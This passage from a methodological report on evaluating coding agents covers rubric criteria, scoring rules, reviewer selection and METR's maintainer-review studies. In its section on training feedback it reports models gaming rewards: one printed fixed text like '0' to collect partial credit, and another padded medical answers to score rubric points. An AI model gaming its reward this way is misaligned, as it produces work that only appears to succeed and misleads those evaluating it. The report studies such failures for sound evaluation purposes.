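### Splitting "other code quality" into three criteria

METR's fifth criterion breaks most of these rules. It covers so many kinds of problem that two reviewers could both record a fault and have completely different ones in mind. Three narrower criteria could replace it:

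| Criterion | A patch fails if | Example of a fail | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | the reviewer can name existing code that could replace part of the patch | a new service that stores users' names and email addresses for 30 seconds, in a project that already has a way to do this | a loop that finds where each grapheme cluster ends, when the existing function only counts the clusters |
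| No needless code | part of the solution can never run or serves no current purpose | a branch for zero clusters when the count is always at least one | a line that stops a loop early to save time |
| Clarity | the reviewer has read a passage and the code around it and still cannot explain what it does or why | a condition that compares a value with 1024 without explaining the number | a function called `findAllBreaks` with a comment that describes what it returns |

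The first failing example comes from Qi and colleagues. Copilot added a service with 14 methods to GitButler, a program for managing code changes. A maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project's query system could already store the data the service handled.

Applying the new criteria to `sliceGraphemeClusters` changes part of METR's assessment. METR criticised the agent for not using the library's function for counting clusters. But that function returns only the number of clusters, so it could not replace the agent's loop, which also records where each cluster ends so that the text can be cut. The patch therefore passes on reuse. It still fails on needless code because of the branch that can never run and the type checks that METR calls redundant.

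It also helps to try each draft on golden patches. For example, an earlier wording of the second criterion might fail any code that the reviewer could delete without changing the results. It would then fail the human version of `sliceGraphemeClusters`, which has a line that stops the loop once it has all the text it needs. Without that line, the function would give the same results more slowly. The criterion in the table allows code that serves another purpose, such as speed.

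A reviewer's own confusion is evidence that the code is unclear. Google asks reviewers to defer to authors on design but treats every question about comprehension as valid, since many later readers will probably have the same question. The fix may be a better explanation rather than different code.

The narrower criteria do not cover everything that METR's version did. None of them clearly covers brittle code. For example, a patch might be short, clear and free of duplication but find a program through a file path that exists only on some computers. Reviewers using these criteria would probably also miss some of the design disagreements that Nachuma and Zibran found, such as objections to a sensible change in the wrong part of a project.

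An evaluator could end the rubric with an open question, such as "Is there any other reason not to merge this patch?", and require a specific answer. If several reviewers give the same reason, it can become a new criterion. But if these answers affect the verdict, much of the old vagueness returns, and if they don't, some patches will pass that the reviewer would reject.

Splitting a criterion can also make a rubric stricter by accident. Suppose that reviewers wrongly record a fault 5% of the time on each criterion, independently of the others. The share of good patches with at least one false fault rises from 5% with one criterion to 14% with three (1 − 0.95³). If any single fault makes a patch unmergeable, more good patches fail. Results from the new rubric would also not be directly comparable with METR's.

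### Does code maintained by agents need to suit people?

Documentation and style rules are useful because people forget details, read slowly and take over each other's work. METR acknowledges that they may matter less to AI systems, which have more memorised knowledge and better short-term memory, work faster and cost less. Future agents might also organise software very differently from current practice. If so, a rubric based on human conventions would penalise agents for omitting things that other agents don't need.

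METR thinks this is somewhat unlikely, because good documentation, tests and code quality seem useful in general as projects grow larger and more complex. It gives no data for this judgement. Similarly, Google argues that consistent code is easier for automated tools to update, since a tool can search for a single pattern. That supports consistency even when no person reads the code. However, the argument fits conventional tools better than language models, which can often recognise the same operation written in several ways.

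The objection is stronger for some criteria than for others. Correct behaviour and the absence of damage matter whoever maintains the code. Tests are useful to an agent too, because it can run them after a change to see what it has broken. Layout rules matter less, and a formatter can often fix violations automatically. Documentation is a mixed case, because an agent may be able to work out what a function does by reading it, but the code may not show the reason for a decision. eng-practices recommends comments for this kind of information.

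Hassan and colleagues expect software engineering to split into one form for people and another for agents, and they want the field to look beyond source code as its central product. Under their proposal, agents would still have to follow project conventions, which people would write down in a guide to best practices that agents can use. People would remain accountable for decisions.

Whether human standards are the right target also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator who wants to know whether today's maintainers would merge a patch should use their standards, even if some are unnecessary. To measure how much useful work an agent could do in a project that agents mostly maintain, an evaluator could reasonably drop the layout rules and require less documentation. If evaluators publish the result for each criterion, readers can recalculate the verdict for either purpose.

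Evaluators could test METR's reply directly by giving agents the same series of tasks in two versions of a project that behave identically, one well documented and consistent and the other not. They could then compare how many tasks the agents complete and what the work costs. The series would have to be long because METR expects the benefits to appear as a project grows.

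## Combining the judgements into one score

A reviewer who applies five criteria to ten patches produces fifty marks. To compare agents, an evaluator has to combine those marks into one score per agent, and the rule for combining them can determine which agent scores highest.

### Five scoring rules

In these formulas, s is 1 if a patch passes a criterion and 0 if it fails. Each rule scores one patch, and the agent's result is the average over all its patches.

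| Rule | Score for one patch |
|---|---|
| All criteria must pass | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ |
| Single decision | 1 if the reviewer would accept the patch, 0 if not |
| Progress | the reviewer's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how far the patch has got towards being mergeable |
| Blockers plus weighted extras | b × (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), where b is 1 if the patch passes every blocker and 0 if not, and each w is the weight of a criterion that is not a blocker |
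| Time to fix | the minutes a person would need to make the patch mergeable (lower is better) |

In its 2025 review, METR passed a patch only if it met every criterion. The average score is then the share of patches with no recorded fault, which is easy to explain. But a single formatting violation fails a patch just as a missing feature does.

With a **single decision**, the reviewer decides how much each fault matters and can account for problems that no criterion covers. However, the resulting score does not show why a patch failed, and reviewers with different priorities can reach opposite decisions about the same faults.

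A progress estimate, such as 80% complete, distinguishes a patch that needs one more comment from one that needs a rewrite. The instructions have to specify whether the percentage refers to the requirements, the code or the working time, because reviewers could mean any of these. An evaluator can also convert the estimates back into passes and fails with a cutoff, as METR did at 80% in its 2026 study.

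Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) use **blockers plus weighted extras** for their benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode*, and report the share of patches that pass every blocker alongside the average score. Without blockers, the formula reduces to a plain weighted share. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) use this plain share in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, with weights of 1 for nice-to-have, 2 for important and 3 for must-have requirements. They explain that a score of 0.8 means the patch satisfies an estimated 80% of the sampled requirements, weighted by importance. It does not mean that the patch has an 80% chance of passing the tests or that 80% of the task is complete.

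A plain share also ignores dependencies between criteria, as *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out for rubrics in general. For example, documentation for a function that doesn't work still earns its full weight. Making correct behaviour a blocker removes that credit.

**Time to fix** is the only one of the five judgements measured in a unit that a project can compare with its own costs. It makes sense to cap each estimate at the time needed to write the change from scratch, since nobody would spend longer than that on a repair. Without the cap, a ten-hour estimate for one hopeless patch would add an hour to the average of ten patches.

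### Why all-or-nothing scores fall so fast

Suppose an agent passes each of five criteria on 80% of its patches, and that the failures are independent, meaning that failing one criterion makes failing another neither more nor less likely. The share of patches that pass all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Adding criteria lowers it further:

| Pass rate on each criterion | All of 5 passed | All of 10 passed |
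|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |

An agent that improves steadily on every criterion can therefore seem to make little progress for a long time and then improve suddenly.

The all-or-nothing score, the share of patches that pass every criterion, depends on how correlated the failures are across criteria. If 80% of patches pass each of the five criteria, the score can be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It is 80% when the same fifth of the patches fails every criterion, and 0% when a different fifth fails each one.

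Failures often cluster because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent passes each of five criteria 95% of the time on easy tasks and 65% of the time on hard ones, and half the tasks are hard. Its average on each criterion is 80%, but it passes all five on 77% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones. That makes 44% overall, compared with 33% if every task were equally hard.

The effect can be much larger with long rubrics. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 43 tasks from companies' existing codebases, with 750 criteria in total, or about 17 per task. Qwen3.7-Max fully satisfied 53.3% of the criteria. If its failures were independent, it would satisfy all 17 criteria of a typical task about once in 44,000 attempts, but it completed three of the 43 tasks. Tasks with few criteria may explain some of the difference, and Liu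 and colleagues allow a small shortfall on a completed task, but most of the difference probably comes from failures clustering in the same tasks.

An all-or-nothing score can't exceed the pass rate on the hardest criterion. Of METR's 15 patches, 14 lacked adequate tests, so at most one could have been mergeable, and correlation between faults could hardly have changed the result.

Good patches can also fail when a rubric requires them to meet every criterion, because the chance of missing at least one grows with the number of criteria. Gerek and colleagues applied their rubrics, which had a median of ten criteria, to the 500 golden patches of SWE-bench Verified. The average score was 81%, but only 59 patches (11.8%) met every criterion. One language model wrote the rubrics and another applied them, so some of the failures may come from unnecessary requirements or grading mistakes. Liu and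 colleagues had experts audit their criteria first, and the patches that developers had accepted for their tasks fully satisfied 736 of the 750 criteria. Before requiring patches to meet every criterion, an evaluator should check how many golden patches would pass.

### An invented example with two agents

In an invented example, agents X and Y write ten patches each, and reviewers mark them on five criteria: behaviour, tests, documentation, formatting and code quality. Four of X's patches are perfect and six fail only on behaviour. All of Y's patches work but lack documentation. A behaviour fault takes 60 minutes to fix, and missing documentation takes 10.

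| Rule | Agent X | Agent Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria must pass | 40% | 0% | X |
| Plain share, equal weights | 88% | 80% | X |
| Behaviour as blocker, other four weighted equally | 40% | 75% | Y |
| Mean time to fix | 36 minutes | 10 minutes | Y |

With behaviour as the blocker, X's six faulty patches score zero and its four perfect ones get full marks, so X averages 40%. Each of Y's patches passes the blocker and three of the four other criteria, so Y averages 75%. X's six faulty patches take 60 minutes each to fix, which averages 36 minutes per patch across all ten, while each of Y's patches takes 10 minutes.

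If the score is a single decision to accept or reject each patch, it depends on the maintainer. One who insists on documentation would accept four of X's patches and none of Y's. Another might accept all ten of Y's and add the documentation later. A score for progress also depends on the reviewer's estimates. If a patch with a behaviour fault is 50% of the way to being mergeable and one without documentation is 90% of the way, X averages 70% and Y averages 90%.

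Small changes to a rule can also reverse the ranking. In the plain share, doubling the weight of behaviour puts Y ahead, 83% to 80%. Making documentation a second blocker reduces Y's 75% to zero. If a behaviour fault took less than 17 minutes to fix, X would have the lower mean time.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

**Time to fix** is the most direct measure for forecasting how useful an agent will be to people who check and finish its work. If the tasks in the example would take a person 80 minutes each, Y's patches could save up to 70 minutes per task and X's up to 44, before subtracting the time spent instructing the agent and reviewing the patch. The reviewer also has to find the faults. Missing documentation is easy to see, but a behaviour fault may reach users before anyone notices it, so X's 36 minutes probably understates how much trouble its patches cause.

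Reviewers' time estimates are rough, so a forecast should include a second measure. If the question is whether today's maintainers would merge the patches, they should make that single decision. If nobody will edit the patches before use, the share that passes every blocker matters more than the average repair time.

To compare models, an evaluator needs a score that still varies when most patches fail. Liu and colleagues report the weighted share of criteria satisfied, with half credit for those partly satisfied, alongside the rate of complete delivery. They used both measures to track three versions of a coding agent built on the same model. The average score rose from 59.4 to 61.3 to 63.0, while the complete-delivery rate stayed at one task in 43. The rise is not conclusive, because each average has a standard error of nearly four points, though testing every version on the same tasks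 makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than that error suggests.

The two measures can also rank models differently. Among the eight main models that Liu and colleagues compared, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came seventh on average score and joint second on complete delivery:

| Model | Average score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 78.1 | 6 of 43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.8 | 4 of 43 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 63.1 | 2 of 43 |
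| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.0 | 4 of 43 |

Neither measure reliably separates DeepSeek from Kimi. Their average scores differ by about two points, with standard errors of nearly four, and their numbers of completed tasks differ by two. When a language model judged the same Qwen3.7-Max patches three times, the number of completed tasks was three, two and three.

**Blockers plus weighted extras** suits comparisons in which most patches pass the blockers. When most fail, nearly every patch scores zero. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit PowerPoint slides, replaced a similar rule because it often gave no credit for partial progress. In one case, an agent added the requested circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place. For coding agents, an evaluator can keep the blocker rule and also report the plain weighted share. Either way, the evaluator has to use the same rubrics for every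 agent, because independently written rubrics may sample different requirements, as Gerek and colleagues note.

### Scores as training feedback

Developers can also use rubric scores to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring rule therefore affects what the model learns as well as its reported results.

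With a plain weighted share, passing a criterion adds its share of the total weight to the score, regardless of the other results. With an all-or-nothing rule and independent criteria, raising the pass rate on one criterion by a percentage point raises the expected score by the product of the other pass rates, in percentage points. With five criteria, that is 0.41 points if the other four pass rates are 80% and 0.0016 points if they are 20%, so a weak model gains almost nothing by improving on one criterion at a time.

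*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested both kinds of rule on small models that answer medical questions. Training on a weighted sum raised one model's score on rubrics like those used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to collect points for easy additions while missing or burying the advice that mattered. When asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

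Sorting the same criteria into groups, each of which had to pass as a whole, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, still far below the untrained model's score. With all the criteria in one group, all attempts in a set got the same score about two thirds of the time. The training method relies on score differences within a set, so those sets contributed nothing to training.

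Partial credit has also caused problems in training models to write code. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment that gave a model a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without errors but produced the wrong output. The model began writing programs that ignored the problem and printed fixed text such as "0". *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewarding the share of tests passed gave more frequent feedback than rewarding only a full pass, but did not reliably produce better programs.

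*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a coding agent trained with a method that grades attempts at the same task together. On a sample of 30 tasks, the agent's average quality score was 4.03, compared with 3.70 for the baseline. Among patches that passed the tests, it won 69.8% of the comparisons on average. A language model did the judging, so human reviewers might not see the same improvement.

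For training, a small set of **blockers plus weighted extras** seems the best starting point, because extras cannot make up for code that does not work. If too many attempts get zero, the developer can soften the rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tolerates one partly satisfied essential criterion, but sets the score to zero if there are two, or if any essential criterion scores below half. The developer should also keep some criteria out of training, since only such criteria revealed the damage in the medical study.

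### Fixing the rule and publishing the marks

An evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the results can also choose the winner. In the invented example, a supporter of X could reasonably argue for strict standards, and a supporter of Y could reasonably argue for saving maintainers' time. Liu and colleagues froze their criteria and weights before evaluating any agent.

The evaluator should write down the blockers, the weights and any cutoff, and decide how to handle missing marks. If a criterion does not apply to a task, its weight should be left out of both the numerator and the denominator. A criterion marked "cannot tell" should not be dropped in this way, because the patch might have failed it and dropping it would then inflate the score. Liu and colleagues withhold the final score until someone has resolved the uncertain mark. The evaluator must also decide whether a run that produces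 no patch counts as zero or is left out of the average.

The evaluator can still change the scoring rule after a trial run on golden patches, because the trial does not reveal how any agent performs. If a problem appears only after the agents' results are in, the evaluator can report both the original and revised scores.

Results for each criterion help a developer see what to work on, which a total does not. X fails on behaviour in 60% of its patches, and Y fails on documentation in all of its patches. But these rates are not enough to recalculate every score, because they don't show which failures occurred on the same patch. The evaluator should therefore publish the full table of marks, with one row per patch and a column for the time to fix, so that readers can apply a different rule.

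## Choosing the reviewers and running the review

The same rubric can give different results depending on who applies it. A maintainer may see at once that a patch duplicates an existing function, while someone new to the project might search for that function and not find it. Evaluators usually choose among their own researchers, contract programmers, and the project's maintainers.

### How much it helps to know the project

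Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared contractors with maintainers on METR's own code. They took five recent issues from an internal repository and split one of them in two, because it described two separate jobs. They have times from both groups for four of the resulting issues:

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Score of the contractor's solution |
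|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9, second part (in a slightly different version) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

Maintainers scored the solutions as they would review pull requests. A solution got 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if it was mergeable despite small flaws, and 1 if it was mergeable as it stood.

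The contractors took about 5.5 to 18.5 times as long. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files, but the contractor spent over an hour and a half on it. According to Kwa and colleagues, contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques the code relied on.

The difference was smaller for reviewing. Contractors took 8 minutes on average to score a solution, and maintainers took 3.5. Maintainers were also much more consistent. The correlations between their scores were 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.50 to 0.60 for contractors. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

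An evaluator can partly make up for this by averaging the scores of several contractors. If two contractors' scores have a correlation of r and their errors are independent, the reliability of an average of k scores is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single contractor's scores have a reliability of r = 0.55, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of seven contractors' scores a reliability of 0.90, about the same as one maintainer's. The seven would spend a total of 56 minutes on a patch that a maintainer scores in 3.5 minutes. Averaging also can't remove an error that all seven share, such as not knowing one of the project's rules.

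These figures come from a handful of issues in one small repository. The maintainers were also colleagues at METR, so they may have agreed more than maintainers of a large public project would.

### Who should judge what

| Reviewers | What they know well | What they are likely to miss | Cost and availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | the rubric and the purpose of the study | the project's unwritten rules | easy to reach, but they may hope for a particular result |
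| Contractors | programming in general | existing code that a patch should reuse, and the project's tools and habits | easy to hire in numbers, but slow on each patch |
| Maintainers | the code, its history and the project's plans | where their own taste differs from their colleagues' | scarce, and hard to recruit more than one or two per project |

Reviewers from outside a project can judge correctness fairly well. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five independent judgements of each. All five agreed on 118 patches (62.4%), and the majority view mostly matched the patches' existing labels. However, none of the developers maintained the projects, so their agreement can't show whether a patch meets requirements that the maintainers never wrote down. The type alias patch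 in METR's 2025 review failed on such a requirement.

Maintainers are also better placed to notice damage to other parts of the codebase. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the Java company Azul, attributes this to their knowledge of the whole codebase. He also thinks that good style is a matter of the individual maintainer's opinion. An evaluator who uses one maintainer per project therefore can't separate that maintainer's expert knowledge from their personal taste.

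Recruiting more maintainers is often unrealistic. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of documentation patches, reports that finding several maintainers for every repository was impractical and that those who took part had different editorial priorities.

It is sensible to divide the work by how reviewers check each criterion. Contractors can run the formatter, check whether the new tests fail on the old code and try the cases that the issue mentions. Maintainers can then spend their time on scope, reuse and the final decision. Researchers can try out the rubric before anyone else sees it.

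An evaluator running a small study could also use issues from its own private code. Its staff maintain that code, and an agent is unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. But few evaluators have enough suitable issues, and their software may not resemble anyone else's.

### How METR ran its 2026 review

For the study it published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email instead of using its own staff again. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents passed the tests about as often on these tasks as on the whole benchmark, so the tasks do not seem unusually easy or hard.

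The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches. These came from existing runs of five models, conducted by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue, so the maintainers could review it much as they review real pull requests.

METR removed the agents' leftover debugging files and asked maintainers to ignore their project's requirements for tests, because nobody had told the agents to delete the files or write proper tests. Ignoring the test requirements probably mattered a lot, since almost every patch in the 2025 review lacked adequate tests.

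Each maintainer could see the same issue up to six times, with patches from five models and sometimes the golden patch. METR therefore divided the work into waves, and no issue appeared twice in one wave. With three issues and three agents, such a schedule might look like this:

| | Issue A | Issue B | Issue C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | agent X | agent Y | agent Z |
| Wave 2 | agent Y | agent Z | agent X |
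| Wave 3 | agent Z | agent X | agent Y |

Each agent appears once in every wave, so if reviewers become stricter over time, the change affects all three agents about equally. The rotation also puts other work between two reviews of the same issue.

METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. The contractors who attempted tasks for Kwa and colleagues instead earned bonuses for success and speed, which encouraged some to guess quickly or give up early and move on to more profitable tasks. Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, and the quality bonus discourages careless work. That bonus may work less well where a project has only one reviewer, because peers from other projects can judge how thorough a review is but not whether it applies the right conventions.

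For each patch, the maintainers filled in a form with these fields:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Decision | accept or request changes |
| Reason for rejection | core functionality, damage to other code, or code quality |
| Progress | how far the patch has got towards being mergeable, from 0% to 100% |
| Review time | how long the review took |
| Baseline time | how long the maintainer would need to write a proper pull request from scratch |
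| Confidence | 1 to 10 |
| Written feedback | free text |

This form is quicker to complete than five separate marks, and it lets the maintainer weigh the faults. But METR reports only the main reason for each rejection, so its results don't show how many faults a patch had. The form also lacks a field for time to fix. If the maintainer's progress percentage refers to working time, multiplying the baseline time by the share of work remaining gives a rough estimate. For example, a patch that is 80% complete on a one-hour task would need another 12 minutes.

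### Leaving out patches that failed the tests

In the main analysis, maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. That left 265 patches to review and saved most of the work of reviewing the roughly 200 that had failed. Counting those as rejected is accurate only if the tests never fail a patch that a maintainer would merge.

The first of METR's two reasons for this assumption is that human reviewers had screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes. This reason is weak because OpenAI's audit, published a month earlier, had found many such tests in the benchmark.

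The second reason is that maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is small, and METR took it from a pilot and a later check rather than selecting it at random. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 1 in 27 runs from 0.1% to 19%.

About 44% of the agents' patches failed the tests. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of those, their overall acceptance rate would rise by about 12 percentage points after METR's adjustment for the golden baseline, half the gap that METR found between the tests and the maintainers. At 3.7%, the rate would rise by 1.6 points, or 2.4 after the adjustment. METR repeated its analysis with a correction of this kind and got similar results, so the assumption probably doesn't distort the main result much, but a random sample of perhaps 100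 failing patches would have tested it better.

### What the maintainers decided

Maintainers accepted only 68% of golden patches. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the automated grader's, on average across the five models. The standard error is 2.7 points, so the gap is much too large to be due to chance in the sample of agent patches. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because METR treated the 68% as exact.

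The maintainers' final decisions might have been too strict, so METR tried counting a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The agents' scores were still about half their test scores, so objections to patches that were almost ready can't explain the whole gap.

The maintainers' reasons for rejection differed between models:

- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet:** Maintainers accepted many more of its patches than those of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also rejected more for faults in core functionality.
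- **Claude Opus 4:** Acceptance barely rose. More patches passed the tests, and maintainers rejected more of them only for code quality.
- **Claude Sonnet 4.5:** The improvement over Opus 4 was mostly in code quality.
- **GPT-5:** Its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 patches that passed the tests, compared with 30 for the older model, so maintainers had more patches in which to find core functionality faults. The increase in those faults therefore doesn't mean that the newer model wrote worse code. Code quality complaints can also increase because the results show only the main reason for each rejection. If a maintainer rejects a patch because it doesn't work, the results leave out any complaint about its style, and such complaints appear only once a later model's patches work.

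### From acceptance rates to time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in 50% of attempts. To estimate it, METR took the benchmark's estimated range for how long each task takes a person and used the geometric mean of the two ends. A task of 15 minutes to an hour, for example, counts as 30 minutes, because √(15 × 60) = 30. METR then fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the logarithm of the task length, and found the length at which the rate is 50%.

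| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The exact figures are unreliable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and some of the horizons fall outside that range. METR also doesn't mention adjusting the figures for the golden baseline. If it made no adjustment, part of the difference between 50 and 8 minutes comes from maintainers being strict with all patches, including human ones. It is safer to conclude that the tests overstate these models' time horizons by a large factor.

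According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR co-author Joel Becker is not very discouraged by the gap between time horizons based on tests and those based on maintainers' decisions. He argues that even a tenfold gap closes quickly if capabilities double every three to six months. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap is about sixfold. Closing it would take about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months, if the time horizon based on maintainers' decisions grows as fast as the one based on tests.

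METR's data are too noisy to test this assumption. The agents' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly when based on maintainers' decisions than when based on tests, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For the time horizon, the interval for the difference in doubling time is more than 13 years wide. METR calls the evidence for a slower trend weak.

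The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The Decoder noted that the study left out GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were already in use. Newer agents may do much better with maintainers, but only a new review could show by how much.

### Did earlier reviews influence later ones?

A maintainer who has already seen three solutions to an issue knows more about it than at the start. That could make the fourth review stricter, because the maintainer knows where to look for mistakes, or more lenient, because an odd approach has become familiar.

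METR found no evidence of an ordering effect. Its regression, which held the model and the issue constant, estimated that the chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points from one wave to the next, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points and a p-value of 0.67.

The test could have missed a moderate change in reviewers' standards, though. The 95% interval runs from a drop of about 6 points per wave to a rise of about 9, and a 6-point drop in each of four further waves would total more than 20 points. Rotating the agents through the waves therefore remains important, because it protects the comparison between agents even if standards do change.

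### Hiding who wrote the patch

Maintainers in METR's study knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. It is less clear how much difference this blinding made.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review the same four pieces of code. Each piece had a randomly assigned label that described its author as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not. The AI label made no detectable difference to how reviewers rated the code or its author, but they rated the same code lower when they thought a junior engineer had written it.

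Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues think this explains why their result differs from that of Gai and colleagues, who found a penalty for AI-assisted authors at a Chinese technology company. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who did not use AI.

The Microsoft result may not carry over to agents for two reasons. First, the label described a human author who had used AI as a tool, so a person was still responsible for the code. Butler and colleagues mention an older study by Huang and colleagues that is closer to the case of an agent. Its participants more often rejected patches they believed a machine had produced by itself. Second, the engineers at Microsoft may have overlooked the label, since only 28 of the 238 written comments on code labelled as AI-assisted mentioned AI.

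In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if it came from an AI than if it came from a human, even when both had passed the project's automatic checks. This held for all eight types of change. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. Survey answers are weaker evidence than an experiment, but this survey at least asked about AI code.

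Labels can also affect how long a review takes. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing code. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as written by a language model. Participants looked at labelled passages for up to 60% longer when the code was complex, although they scanned it no more thoroughly. Twelve participants said they had applied different criteria to the labelled code, such as paying more attention to logic. An evaluator comparing review times for agent-written and human-written code should therefore hide the source, even if the verdicts would be the same.

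Hiding the author's identity completely is difficult. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021) concealed authors' names in 5,217 code reviews by 300 engineers. Reviewers could still often guess the author, doing so in 77% of ordinary reviews according to the newsletter RDEL's *Does removing author identity in code reviews reduce bias?*. Guessing was easier because the engineers knew their colleagues and what those colleagues were working on. Google's *Using research to make code review more equitable* reports that review times and quality appeared unchanged when authors were anonymous.

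AI-written code often has typical mistakes and a typical style, so METR does not claim that its maintainers couldn't recognise agents' work. An evaluator can test the blinding by asking reviewers, after they submit their verdict on each patch, to guess whether a human or an agent wrote it. With 100 patches, half of them written by humans, pure guessing would usually give between 40 and 60 correct answers. Many more than 60 would mean the blinding had largely failed.

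A maintainer may remember merging a golden patch, or even writing it. If that made maintainers more lenient, the golden baseline would be too high, and METR's adjustment would make the agents look worse than they are. Using new human patches that the maintainers haven't seen would avoid this problem, but would require people to write them.

### No second attempt and no automatic checks

In ordinary development, a maintainer who requests changes usually gets a revised patch. The agents in the study had only one attempt, while the golden patches were finished versions that may already have been revised after several rounds of comments. METR therefore doesn't claim to compare AI with people under equal conditions, or to have found a basic limit on what agents can do. It thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining faults. For future work, METR suggests a fairer comparison that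 would measure how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including revisions.

The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that a project runs on every pull request. METR could not keep these running on old versions of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. Telling them this about every patch can't favour one agent over another, but it may have made them less alert to code that didn't work. Without a linter, they also had to spot formatting faults by eye. An evaluator could run the linter separately and attach its report, if an old enough version of the linter still works.

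### What reviewers should see

Reviewers need the text of the issue, since they can't otherwise tell what the patch should do. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt displayed with the AI label, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. Reviewers also need the changed lines, the rest of the repository and the project's guidelines for contributors. They shouldn't see the author's name or job title, given the bias against junior engineers at Microsoft. The simplest way to hide both is to submit every patch from the same account.

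Deciding whether to include the agent's own description of its patch is harder. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 33,596 pull requests from five agents with how reviewers responded. OpenAI's Codex used the most headings and lists and had the highest merge rate, 82.6%, compared with 43% for GitHub's Copilot. In general, pull requests with more structured descriptions received faster responses.

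Watanabe and colleagues caution that these pull requests may have contained easier changes or better code. Light review may be another explanation. Half of Codex's pull requests were closed or merged within 0.02 hours (just over a minute), which is hardly enough time for a review, so in many cases the person who had asked Codex for the change probably merged it without much checking.

A comparison within one agent gives less reason to think that layout matters. Qi and colleagues compared 41 merged and 70 unmerged Copilot patches for speed problems, all closed without any human comment. The two groups' descriptions had similar lengths, headings and claims.

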